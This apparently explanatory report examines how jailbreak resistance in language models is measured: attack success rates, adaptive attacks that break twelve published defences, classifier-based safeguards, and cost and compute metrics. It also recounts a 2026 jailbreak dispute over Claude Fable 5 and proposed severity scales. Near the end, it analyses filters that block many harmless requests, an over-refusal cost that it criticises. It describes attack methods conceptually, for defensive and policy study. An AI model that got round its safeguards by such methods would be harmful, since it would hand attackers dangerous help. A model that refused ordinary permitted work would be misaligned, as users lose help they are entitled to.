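Li and colleagues' study shows how the parts fit together at a larger scale. They took about 22,000 prompts from five public sets and gave them to 32 open-weight models. Some of the prompts were plain requests, while others came already wrapped in one of 56 known jailbreak techniques. A second language model, which its developers had trained to recognise unsafe text, read each answer and classified it. The attack success rate was then

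$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of unsafe answers}}{\text{number of unsafe prompts}} \times 100\%.$$

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Li and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer contained harmful material.

The judge does not always give the same verdict on the same text, so they ran it nine times on every response and took the majority verdict. This greatly reduces random errors but not consistent ones. If a judge made independent mistakes 10% of the time, a majority of nine would be wrong less than once in 1,000 responses. But a judge that mistakes confident nonsense about chemistry for real instructions will probably make the same mistake all nine times.

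The reported success rate also depends on how researchers combine the results. For each model and prompt set, Li and colleagues took the highest success rate among the attacks that add guiding text, then averaged these rates over the five sets. This is a harsher test than averaging over all the attacks, but milder than picking the best attack for each request, as a real attacker would.

### Which attackers current scoreboards assume

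Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a safety ranking on December 1, 2026. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a score built from five evaluations. Four are adapted from public evaluations, and the fifth tests whether models still refuse harmful requests under common adversarial techniques. The score also rewards answering harmless requests about the same subjects, but gives refusals more weight. It covers only harms that almost everybody condemns and excludes matters of judgement such as political bias.

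Artificial Analysis says that the test simulates a "motivated actor". It tests closed models through their developers' own services, and runs open-weight models on its own machines without any separate safety filters. Omitting the filters is sensible because people who download a model can do the same, but they can also retrain it, which is a much stronger attack than a common prompting technique. The index represents an attacker who tries well-known jailbreaks but does not study a particular model until it breaks. Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated attacks in later versions.

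Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is closer to a security test. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public contests in which people try to break models whose names they don't know. It has paid more than $1 million in prizes, and Kahn (2026) reported in October, in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that the new round offered another $300,000. The company takes attacks from the contests for its benchmarks and keeps the benchmark items private so that developers can't train on them.

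The tracker's figures for chemical and biological weapons are the chance that a single attempt breaks a model. In November 2026, the chemical figure was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Few attackers stop after one attempt. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would have about a 51% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra and about a 95% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon.

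Gray Swan's contest data suggest that jailbreak attempts are far from independent. In one set of figures, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, an average of about 1,260 each, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model. If every message had the same 2.8% chance, a person who sent 1,260 would almost certainly succeed at least once. Yet only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, did. Some of the others may have sent just a few messages, but the figures are also consistent with large differences in skill. If skill does matter that much, the average success rate overstates the threat from a typical attacker and understates the threat from the best ones.

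The benchmark and the contests also imply different attackers. The benchmark's attacker uses a good collection of jailbreaks, which skilled people developed against other models, on a new one. Contestants can adapt to each refusal, but they can't use what is publicly known about a particular model because Gray Swan hides the models' names. Hiding the names makes the comparison fairer, but it gives contestants less information than an attacker would have under Kerckhoffs's principle.

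### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) is the clearest comparison so far of jailbreak tests with fixed prompts and with adaptive attackers. In it, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities and smaller organisations broke twelve published defences. They adjusted existing attacks to each defence and gave them much more computing power than the defences' inventors had used.

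All of their attacks repeat the same cycle. The attacker proposes some candidate prompts, scores them by how the system responds, selects the most promising and uses them to produce the next batch. The four families of attack differ in who or what does the proposing:

- Gradient-based attacks calculate which changes to the text should make the forbidden answer more likely. Nasr and colleagues consider these unreliable for text.
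- In reinforcement learning, a language model suggests attacks and receives a reward when they work, and training on these rewards makes its suggestions better.
- Search-based attacks keep a population of prompts, and a language model rewrites the most successful ones, somewhat as a breeder selects plants.
- In human red-teaming, people do the work. More than 500 took part in an online contest.

Nasr and colleagues considered three levels of access: white-box, black-box with word probabilities, and black-box with text only. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work.

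The table gives their results from automated attacks. For Data Sentinel, the figure is the model's accuracy on a task that the attacker substituted for the user's.

| Defence | How it works | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text for the model | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a safety prompt tuned against known attacks | 98% |
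| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Screens text with a separate classifier | Over 90% |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | Over 90% |
| Model Armor | Screens text with a separate classifier | Over 90% |
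| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input distracts a model from a secret test task | Over 80% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 95% |

Most of these defences looked excellent before attackers adapted to them. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant reads emails and documents for a user. The original MetaSecAlign paper reported a 2% attack success rate on the same benchmark. The original Data Sentinel paper even included some adaptive attacks, and reported that the defence detected almost all of them.

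Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to confirm that none had merely fooled the automated judge. They also saw no measurable difference between the attacks that worked on models with prompt-based defences and those that worked on the same models without them, so these defences had filtered out a list of known attacks without fixing the underlying weakness.

Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker some generous advantages. In the attacks on detectors, the search program received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a company would not normally show to customers. They also set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. The defences faced different benchmarks, so the table doesn't show which is best, and PIGuard's 71% doesn't necessarily mean it is stronger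 than the others.

### MELON and the value of a secret

MELON shows how much protection a secret design provides. It protects an assistant that reads outside documents and can take actions such as sending email. It runs the assistant normally and records its actions, then runs it again on the same documents with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. The second run still contains any instruction hidden in a document, but no longer contains a user's request to send an email. If the assistant takes the same action in both runs, MELON attributes the action to the document and raises an alarm.

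Nasr and colleagues first attacked MELON with a search program that had no information about the second run. The attack still succeeded 76% of the time, because the program found by chance hidden instructions that the assistant followed in the first run but not in the second. They then gave the program a full description of the published design. It quickly began writing instructions that applied only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

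So the attacker's ignorance of the design protected the defender in 19 cases out of 100. That helps in practice, but not against an attacker who has read the MELON paper. The design is also a poor secret by Kerckhoffs's standard, because it is hard to replace. Changing the wording of the summary request might not be enough, because an attacker who knows about the second run can try to write a condition that covers many wordings. Replacing the second run itself would mean designing a new defence.

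### People against programs

The search program succeeded 69% of the time and the human contestants 100% on a selected group of defences and tasks. The contestants produced 265 successful attacks on the Spotlighting defence, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

The comparison sets one program against the combined efforts of hundreds of people. A task counted as broken if the contestants collectively broke it, so the 100% is a poor measure of how well one person would do. It is still the right figure for a company with a public chatbot, which has to withstand its best attackers. The result also means that a developer who tests only with programs will miss some attacks that people would find.

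### Classifiers that survived longer

Apart from Model Armor, whose design is proprietary, the detectors in that study were small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Anthropic put far more work into a similar idea in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025). The researchers wrote rules for what a model may and may not discuss. For example, it may explain common medicines but not how to obtain restricted chemicals. They then used language models to turn the rules into large numbers of synthetic examples, including many translations and jailbreak-style rewordings. One classifier trained on these examples screens the user's input, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

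Anthropic invited people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single technique that would work on most harmful requests in a domain. Here, the technique had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. The 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours by Anthropic's estimate, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The improved version refused only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic than an unprotected model and used about 24% more compute. It reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%.

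Anthropic then opened a public demonstration of the system for a week in February 2025, and 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to break it. Four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The earlier result was accurate, but a few thousand hours without a success did not mean that no universal jailbreak existed.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., January 2026) describes the second generation, in which a classifier reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because attackers had learned to split harmful content into pieces that looked harmless on their own. A first check, which uses much less compute, reads signals inside the model for all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the classifier. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got answers to all eight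 target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's.

A month later, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute published an automated attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*. It produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers, learning only whether the classifier had flagged each attempt. People had done better than programs in Nasr and colleagues' contest, but this program did without human help what almost all of the human attackers had failed to do. The attack triggered a very large number of flags, so a company could notice it early by tracking flags across an account. It would be hard to stop by looking at each conversation separately.

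Hours spent attacking a system are useful evidence if readers know who the attackers were and what they could see. A team that has read the classifier's rules may provide better evidence in 100 hours than hobbyists who share no information provide in 3,000. Even so, the classifiers clearly raised the effort an attack requires, and calling them simply "broken" would hide that.

### The price of an attack

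FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, estimates how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

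Timm and colleagues broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Some blocks carry the harmful request, for instance by embedding it in a document with gaps to fill. Others add a false claim of authority, encode the text or follow up on the model's first answer. There are more than 100 million valid combinations. They tested 1,000 random combinations on each model, then 500 that experts had put together.

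| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference on the weaker models. About 6% of random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of expert-guided ones. But the experts mostly exploited weak points that random search had already found. Across the two weaker models and five areas, the success rates of the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean they ranked the weak points identically. This suggests that random testing, even without experts, can show a developer where to start, at least on a model with obvious weaknesses.

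Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in each of the other areas they found about as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3, or more.

According to FAR.AI's launch article, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find for someone using FAR.AI's own tools, not what anyone would pay for it. An attacker who had to build the tools first would spend more, while one who copied a working jailbreak from a forum would spend nothing.

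The $14,000 for the two stronger models is a lower bound, because FAR.AI found no jailbreak whose cost it could calculate. When 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about four in 1,000, by the usual 95% confidence interval. More failed attacks would raise the bound even if the model stayed the same, so the figure depends partly on how many attacks FAR.AI tried.

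A more serious limitation for a security test is that Timm and colleagues leave out attacks that learn from the target's responses, which they call dynamic. These include boundary point jailbreaking and every automated attack in Nasr and colleagues' study. The leaderboard is therefore a fixed test, even though its collection of prepared attacks is huge. Timm and colleagues acknowledge this and present their standard as a minimum. Models that fail have weaknesses that competitors have already learned to fix, but passing does not show that a model can resist an adaptive attacker.

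The 75% threshold also excludes techniques that would serve most attackers well, such as one that works on 70% of requests in every area. Still, a reusable technique matters more than a lucky success, because building a weapon would take answers to many questions, and an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each one would give the company more chances to notice.

### Counting computation

Money is an awkward unit for measuring an attack's effort because prices change. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, instead count the arithmetic operations an attack uses. They borrow the idea from classical security, where a system's *work factor* is the effort needed to break it. In their example, one model writes a defamatory article on the first request, and another refuses nine attempts and complies on the tenth. A test that allows ten attempts gives both models a 100%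 attack success rate.

Suppose that an attacker may make up to $\lambda$ attempts at each request. Let $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ be the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within that limit, and $\bar{C}(\lambda)$ the average number of operations it uses per request. Plotting the first against the second for different values of $\lambda$ gives a *risk-compute curve*, which shows how much an attacker gains from more computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues summarise the curve by the computation needed to succeed on half of the requests:

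$$C_{50} = \min_{\lambda}\,\big\{\,\bar{C}(\lambda) : \hat{R}(\lambda) \ge 0.5\,\big\}.$$

If the attack never reaches 50% within the permitted attempts, $C_{50}$ is infinite.

Researchers tried three attacks on ten small open models. One puts the request into ready-made templates, one has a second language model keep rewriting the request, and one uses gradients to search for a string of characters. Against a 7-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the template attack needed about 23 trillion operations to reach 50% success, the rewriting attack 39 trillion and the gradient attack 400 trillion.

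The gradient attack took 20 times as many resources against this model as against a model from the same family with half a billion weights, while the templates took only 2.8 times as many. A developer who tested only with gradients would believe that the larger model was far harder to break, but an attacker would use the templates instead.

Safety training had mixed effects too. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. The rewriting attack's success rate fell from 98% to 75%, but the gradient attack's rose from 36% to 67%. In the Tulu3 model family, the version from early in training was harder to break than the finished one. Some of these reversals also appear in standard success rates, but the computation shows whether they would matter to an attacker.

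All of these attacks take very little computation. The gradient attack took the most, at 3 to 10 hours on a single graphics processor for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request. Researchers can use the operation counts to rank small models, but none of these models would delay a serious attacker. The counts also leave out the attacker's own time. In FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, people took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes to prepare the three attacks, and each attack then worked on almost any request.

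### Answers that only look harmful

Whether testers report success rates, hours or dollars, they first have to decide what counts as a successful attack. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly and colleagues (2024) showed that counting every answer that isn't a refusal exaggerates how well jailbreaks work, because a model can agree to help and then write something vague or wrong. Their own judge gives each answer the score

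$$\text{score} = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c}{2},$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $s$ and $c$ rate how specific and how convincing the answer is, on scales from 0 to 1. Suppose a model cheerfully agrees to explain how to make a bomb, then says only to gather materials and assemble them carefully. A judge that looks for refusals would count this as a complete success. With a specificity of 0 and a rating of 0.2 for being convincing, it would score 0.1 here.

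Souly and colleagues' scores agreed better with human judgement than those of earlier automated judges, and many jailbreaks that had seemed highly effective scored poorly. However, an answer can be convincing but wrong, and a judge without expert knowledge can't always tell.

Judges can also make the opposite mistake. If a model apologises and refuses but then supplies the full content, a judge that considers only the apology will count the answer as safe.

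An attack program that trains against an automated judge may also learn to fool the judge instead of breaking the model. Checking successes by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did, catches this, but it is slow and requires relevant expertise for weapons questions.

Nikolić and colleagues (2025) found a way around the need for experts in *The Jailbreak Tax*. They trained models to refuse harmless questions whose answers are easy to check, such as maths problems, then used jailbreaks to get past the refusals and marked the answers. The *jailbreak tax* is the share of the model's accuracy that is lost in the process:

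$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{accuracy under the jailbreak}}{\text{normal accuracy}}.$$

A model that normally solves 90% of the problems but only 45% when jailbroken has a jailbreak tax of 50%. Nikolić and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks and found that the tax varied widely, reaching up to 92%. Jailbreaks that force a model to work through an encoding or a complicated rewording can make it much worse at the task.

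The tax can change which attack looks most dangerous. An attack that gets past refusals 99% of the time but has a 92% tax leaves the attacker with about 8% of the model's normal performance. An attack that succeeds 60% of the time with no tax ranks second by success rate alone, but it leaves the attacker with 60%.

Developers can't count on the tax for protection, because attackers can look for jailbreaks that avoid it. In Struppek and colleagues' test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the jailbroken model kept nearly all of its normal ability on biology, chemistry and coding tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the Kimi model's offensive hacking skills before publishing its weights. A jailbreak doesn't give a model skills it lacks, so a real reduction could limit the harm even after an attacker has got past every refusal.

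## How serious a single jailbreak is

In June 2026, one reported jailbreak helped take two of the world's most capable language models offline. US officials and the developer, Anthropic, disagreed about whether the jailbreak had given anyone a dangerous ability. An attack success rate could not have settled this disagreement, because it measures how often an attack works, not how much the attacker gains.

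### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same model, which Anthropic describes as better than any other at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work in a programme called Glasswing. Fable 5 was open to the public, so Anthropic added classifiers to block dangerous hacking requests.

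Within days, researchers at Amazon got past some of those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their method led the model to identify a number of vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June 11 to express concern.

Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time the next day. It used export controls, which normally keep sensitive goods and technology from going abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from both models. The ban included foreigners living in the United States, even Anthropic's own foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The US had never used these powers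 to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents*, an analysis by the think tank CNAS (2026).

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier to block the technique Amazon had reported. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

### Two accounts of one report

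Officials told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and had released Fable 5 anyway. They also accused the company of failing to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity. WIRED reported on June 17 that officials wanted guardrails that nobody could circumvent, and that they cited findings by the National Security Agency. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the release, and that US and British government testers had helped attack the safeguards beforehand.

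The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic responded to Amazon's warning. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic at first dismissed the problem and refused to do anything. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused. If the administration source's account is right, the government was partly punishing a slow response, which is a separate complaint from the model being unsafe to begin with.

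The jailbreak may have been only part of the reason for the shutdown. Officials had already threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to a Mythos model. Anthropic's side says it withdrew that access without needing a threat. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) linked the June 12 order to suspicions that a China-linked group had used Mythos 5.

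Anthropic published its defence the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It described the technique as narrow and said it had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The statement left out the most worrying part, the exploit code, which appeared only in the fuller account on June 30. Anthropic still considered the results harmless at that point.

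Katie Moussouris, an independent expert who runs Luta Security, read the report and sided with Anthropic. She told The Atlantic that IT experts had asked Fable 5 to help find and patch bugs, and that this was "the model working as intended" for defence (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic had given her the report, but she said it was not paying her.

On June 26, CNAS called the severity of the jailbreak contested and reported that researchers at several other companies had also got past the safeguards. It also noted that, according to Anthropic's own documentation for Fable 5, the UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic maintains that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

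Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because much of the evidence never became public. According to Anthropic, the directive contained no specific details of the government's concern. The public knows Amazon's report only from Anthropic's and Moussouris's descriptions. Officials did not release the NSA findings or their evidence about the China-linked group.

### The case for a zero-jailbreak rule

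A demand for guardrails that nobody can circumvent amounts to a rule that a developer may not offer a powerful model to the public while anyone can jailbreak it. An argument for that rule needs three premises:

1. Getting past the safeguards gives a user a dangerous capability.
2. The user could not get the same capability from other models or tools.
3. Developers can build a model whose safeguards nobody can get past.

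If all three were true, a single jailbreak would prove that the developer had released something dangerous that it could have made safe. Cryptographers can be this strict about ciphers because a practical attack usually exposes what the cipher was supposed to hide, and they can switch to a cipher with no known practical attack.

**Does every bypass give a dangerous capability?** Not if the safeguards also block harmless requests. In early July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and shouldn't block, with four categories of request:

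| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, breaking into a system to test it | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
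| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow |

The precautionary blocking creates a *safety margin*, a band of probably harmless requests that the filter refuses because a few might be harmful. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only gets answers to requests in this margin, which the company would have answered if its filter were more precise. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a class of them. In Anthropic's view, all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by June 30 were minor.

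Anthropic's own categories leave some doubt about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and writes that it blocks automatic exploit generation, yet Amazon's technique produced code that demonstrated an exploit. Code that exploits a simple, known flaw is far from a serious weapon, but producing it goes beyond finding and fixing bugs.

A jailbreak that produces only a harmless answer can also show that a filter is weak, and an attacker can try to extend it. The British testers needed only days to extend theirs from single exchanges to longer tasks. Developers should therefore treat any bypass as a reason to look for worse ones, even though the bypass alone doesn't show that anyone has obtained a dangerous capability.

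A jailbreak's seriousness depends partly on whether it gives the user anything new. Security researchers use *uplift* to mean what a model lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow. Anthropic tested for uplift by giving the same tasks to weaker models. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own weaker models.

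This is good evidence that Amazon's examples gave no uplift. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because Amazon's researchers did not need to push it to its limit before reporting it. On harder targets, the same technique might have helped Fable 5 find flaws that the other models miss. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos. In a more convincing test, someone other than Anthropic would try the technique on increasingly difficult flaws and continue past the point where the weaker models fail.

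Uplift also depends on which other models are available. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that two rival models were far cheaper to break than Fable 5 in its tests, and an attacker can choose whichever model is easiest to break. Strict enforcement against one company therefore protects the public only from abilities that less protected models lack. But judging jailbreaks by uplift can be too lenient. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, no single jailbreak will show much uplift, even as the total danger from available models keeps growing.

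The premise that anyone can build a model without jailbreaks has the least support. Anthropic thinks full resistance is probably impossible for any model, and CNAS considers all models vulnerable in principle. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that a NIST scientist published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports a later universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, although FAR.AI had found none in that model.

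Without this premise, a zero-jailbreak rule bans the public release of any model above some level of capability. Anthropic objected that the standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading developers. This objection will persuade people who want those models released. Someone who believes that only vetted users should have a model this good at hacking could accept the halt, but should then argue for restricting capable models directly. Finding one more jailbreak adds little to that argument, since everyone already expected jailbreaks to exist.

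The government lifted the controls without requiring a perfect block, after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The 99% figure comes from a fixed test of the technique as Amazon described it. An attacker could vary the technique or repeat it until an attempt got through. Anthropic answers that the few responses that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, which is again a claim about severity.

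### Scoring jailbreaks like software flaws

Software companies have long had to live with flaws they can't eliminate. For nearly two decades, they have used a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), to rate the severity of each flaw from 0 to 10. Anthropic proposed a similar scale for jailbreaks when Fable 5 returned, and is drafting it with Google, Microsoft and other companies, including Amazon, whose report had started the dispute.

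The draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, has five levels: none, low, medium, high and critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The highest score is for work at the level of a human expert, or work that greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score is lower if an expert has to pick the few useful answers out of many bad ones.
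- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack. The skill in question is skill with language models, because capability gain already covers expertise in hacking.
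- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. One that is already public gets the full score. One that took specialists months to find, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, gets zero.

The assessors add up the scores and convert the total into a level. If the capability gain is zero, however, they stop there and rate the jailbreak "none", no matter how easy or well known it is. They may raise the level the total gives, for instance if the model has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, but they may never lower it.

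Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell that month would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would score zero for capability gain, because attackers could find the flaw with any vulnerability scanner.

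The following example compares Amazon's technique with a hypothetical universal jailbreak that gives expert-level help with many kinds of attack. It uses a simplified scale that scores each criterion from 0 to 4 and weights them equally. The scores for Amazon's technique are guesses based on public descriptions.

| Criterion | Amazon's technique, no uplift | Amazon's technique, slight uplift | Universal jailbreak, secret | Universal jailbreak, posted online |
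|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Breadth | Not scored | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Discoverability | Not scored | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | Rated "none" | 9 | 11 | 15 |

The rating of Amazon's technique depends almost entirely on whether assessors give it a 0 or a 1 for capability gain. At 0, they stop the assessment and no urgent action is needed. At 1, the technique gets seven more points for being easy to use and easy to find, which puts it only two points behind a secret jailbreak that could help experts attack many different systems. One weakness of adding equally weighted scores is that ease and publicity can make up for a trivial capability gain. Multiplying capability gain by breadth would separate the two clearly, giving Amazon's technique a 1 and the secret jailbreak a 16. The draft allows assessors to raise the secret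 jailbreak's level, but not to lower the level of a trivial one.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about capability gain, so a shared scale wouldn't have ended their dispute in June. But they could have used it to identify the experiment to run, the comparison with weaker models, before anyone switched off a product with hundreds of millions of users.

### Other scales and their critics

CNAS proposed four criteria a few days before Anthropic proposed its own four. Roughly, universality is how many requests a jailbreak works on, "unlocks" is how dangerous the resulting material is, and diffusion is how many people could obtain the technique. The fourth, depth, has no counterpart among Anthropic's criteria. It is whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange, over a longer conversation or while the model carries out a long task by itself. Depth matters especially for hacking, because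 breaking into a network takes many steps and a jailbreak that works for only one answer would leave the attacker to do the rest.

CNAS also wants the government to assess jailbreaks. CAISI and the NSA would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and choose a response based on the results. The mildest response would be to fix that jailbreak, and stronger ones would be to limit the model to people with verified identities or to cut off public access. In the Fable 5 case, the government went almost directly to the strongest of these.

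By November, the idea had spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed a CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks mainly by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble the criteria in Anthropic's draft.

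Experience with software flaws gives some reason for caution about severity scores. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites research which found that choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity score alone was no better than choosing at random. The scores measure how bad a flaw could be in theory, but not whether attackers are using it or can reach the affected machine. A newer system estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days, and can help organisations reduce risk by the same amount with an eighth of the work. The US cybersecurity agency has since stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal bodies on CVSS.

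A severity score for jailbreaks could go wrong in the same way as CVSS. Resilient Cyber gives the example of a technique that works equally well on a customer service chatbot and on a model that can change a company's live computer systems. The technique would get one score, even though it could do far more damage in the second case. Anthropic's criteria describe the jailbreak and the attacker, so each customer has to work out what the model could reach in its own deployment. Resilient Cyber expects most customers won't do this, since most never did it for CVSS.

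Companies also have a conflict of interest when they score jailbreaks of their own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to understate what outside testers find, because they like to boast of surviving such tests. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the developer of Grok. The report included partly redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale, but they want an independent organisation, of the kind computer security has had since 1988, to receive reports, score them and notify every affected company.

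Confidentiality agreements make outside checks even harder. OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers for jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons, but both require them to keep their findings secret. Anthropic requires this even after it has fixed the problem. After the shutdown, Anthropic opened a separate channel for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5, which doesn't pay researchers but lets them publish at an agreed time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because the two subjects don't differ in a way that would explain it.

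### What strict filters cost

Anthropic made the safety margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model, knowing that the filter would block many harmless requests. The classifier it added in June flags even more of them, especially during routine coding and debugging. When the filter blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the user usually gets a weaker answer rather than a refusal. Users still complained, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes reports of blocked questions about basic biology and tighter restrictions on coding. Resilient Cyber's author triggered the filter while using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks.

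Filters cause so many false alarms mainly because attackers are rare. Suppose that a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious, and that its filter catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It stops 99 attacks and blocks about 50,000 innocent requests. The share of blocked requests that are malicious is

$$\frac{99}{99 + 50{,}000} \approx 0.2\%,$$

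or about one in 500. A filter that is right more than 99% of the time is therefore wrong almost every time it blocks something.

Now suppose the company widens the safety margin so that the filter catches 99.9% of the malicious requests, but false alarms rise to 2%. The filter stops, on average, 0.9 more attacks and blocks about 150,000 more innocent requests, or roughly 167,000 for each additional attack stopped. That could be a good trade if the attack would have shut down a hospital, but it would be a bad one if the attacker wanted a bug that any scanner can find, so the company needs some estimate of severity to choose a sensible margin.

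The calculation also overstates the filter's benefit, because a blocked attacker can try again. A fixed filter becomes less useful as attackers learn to get around it, but the burden on everyone else stays the same.

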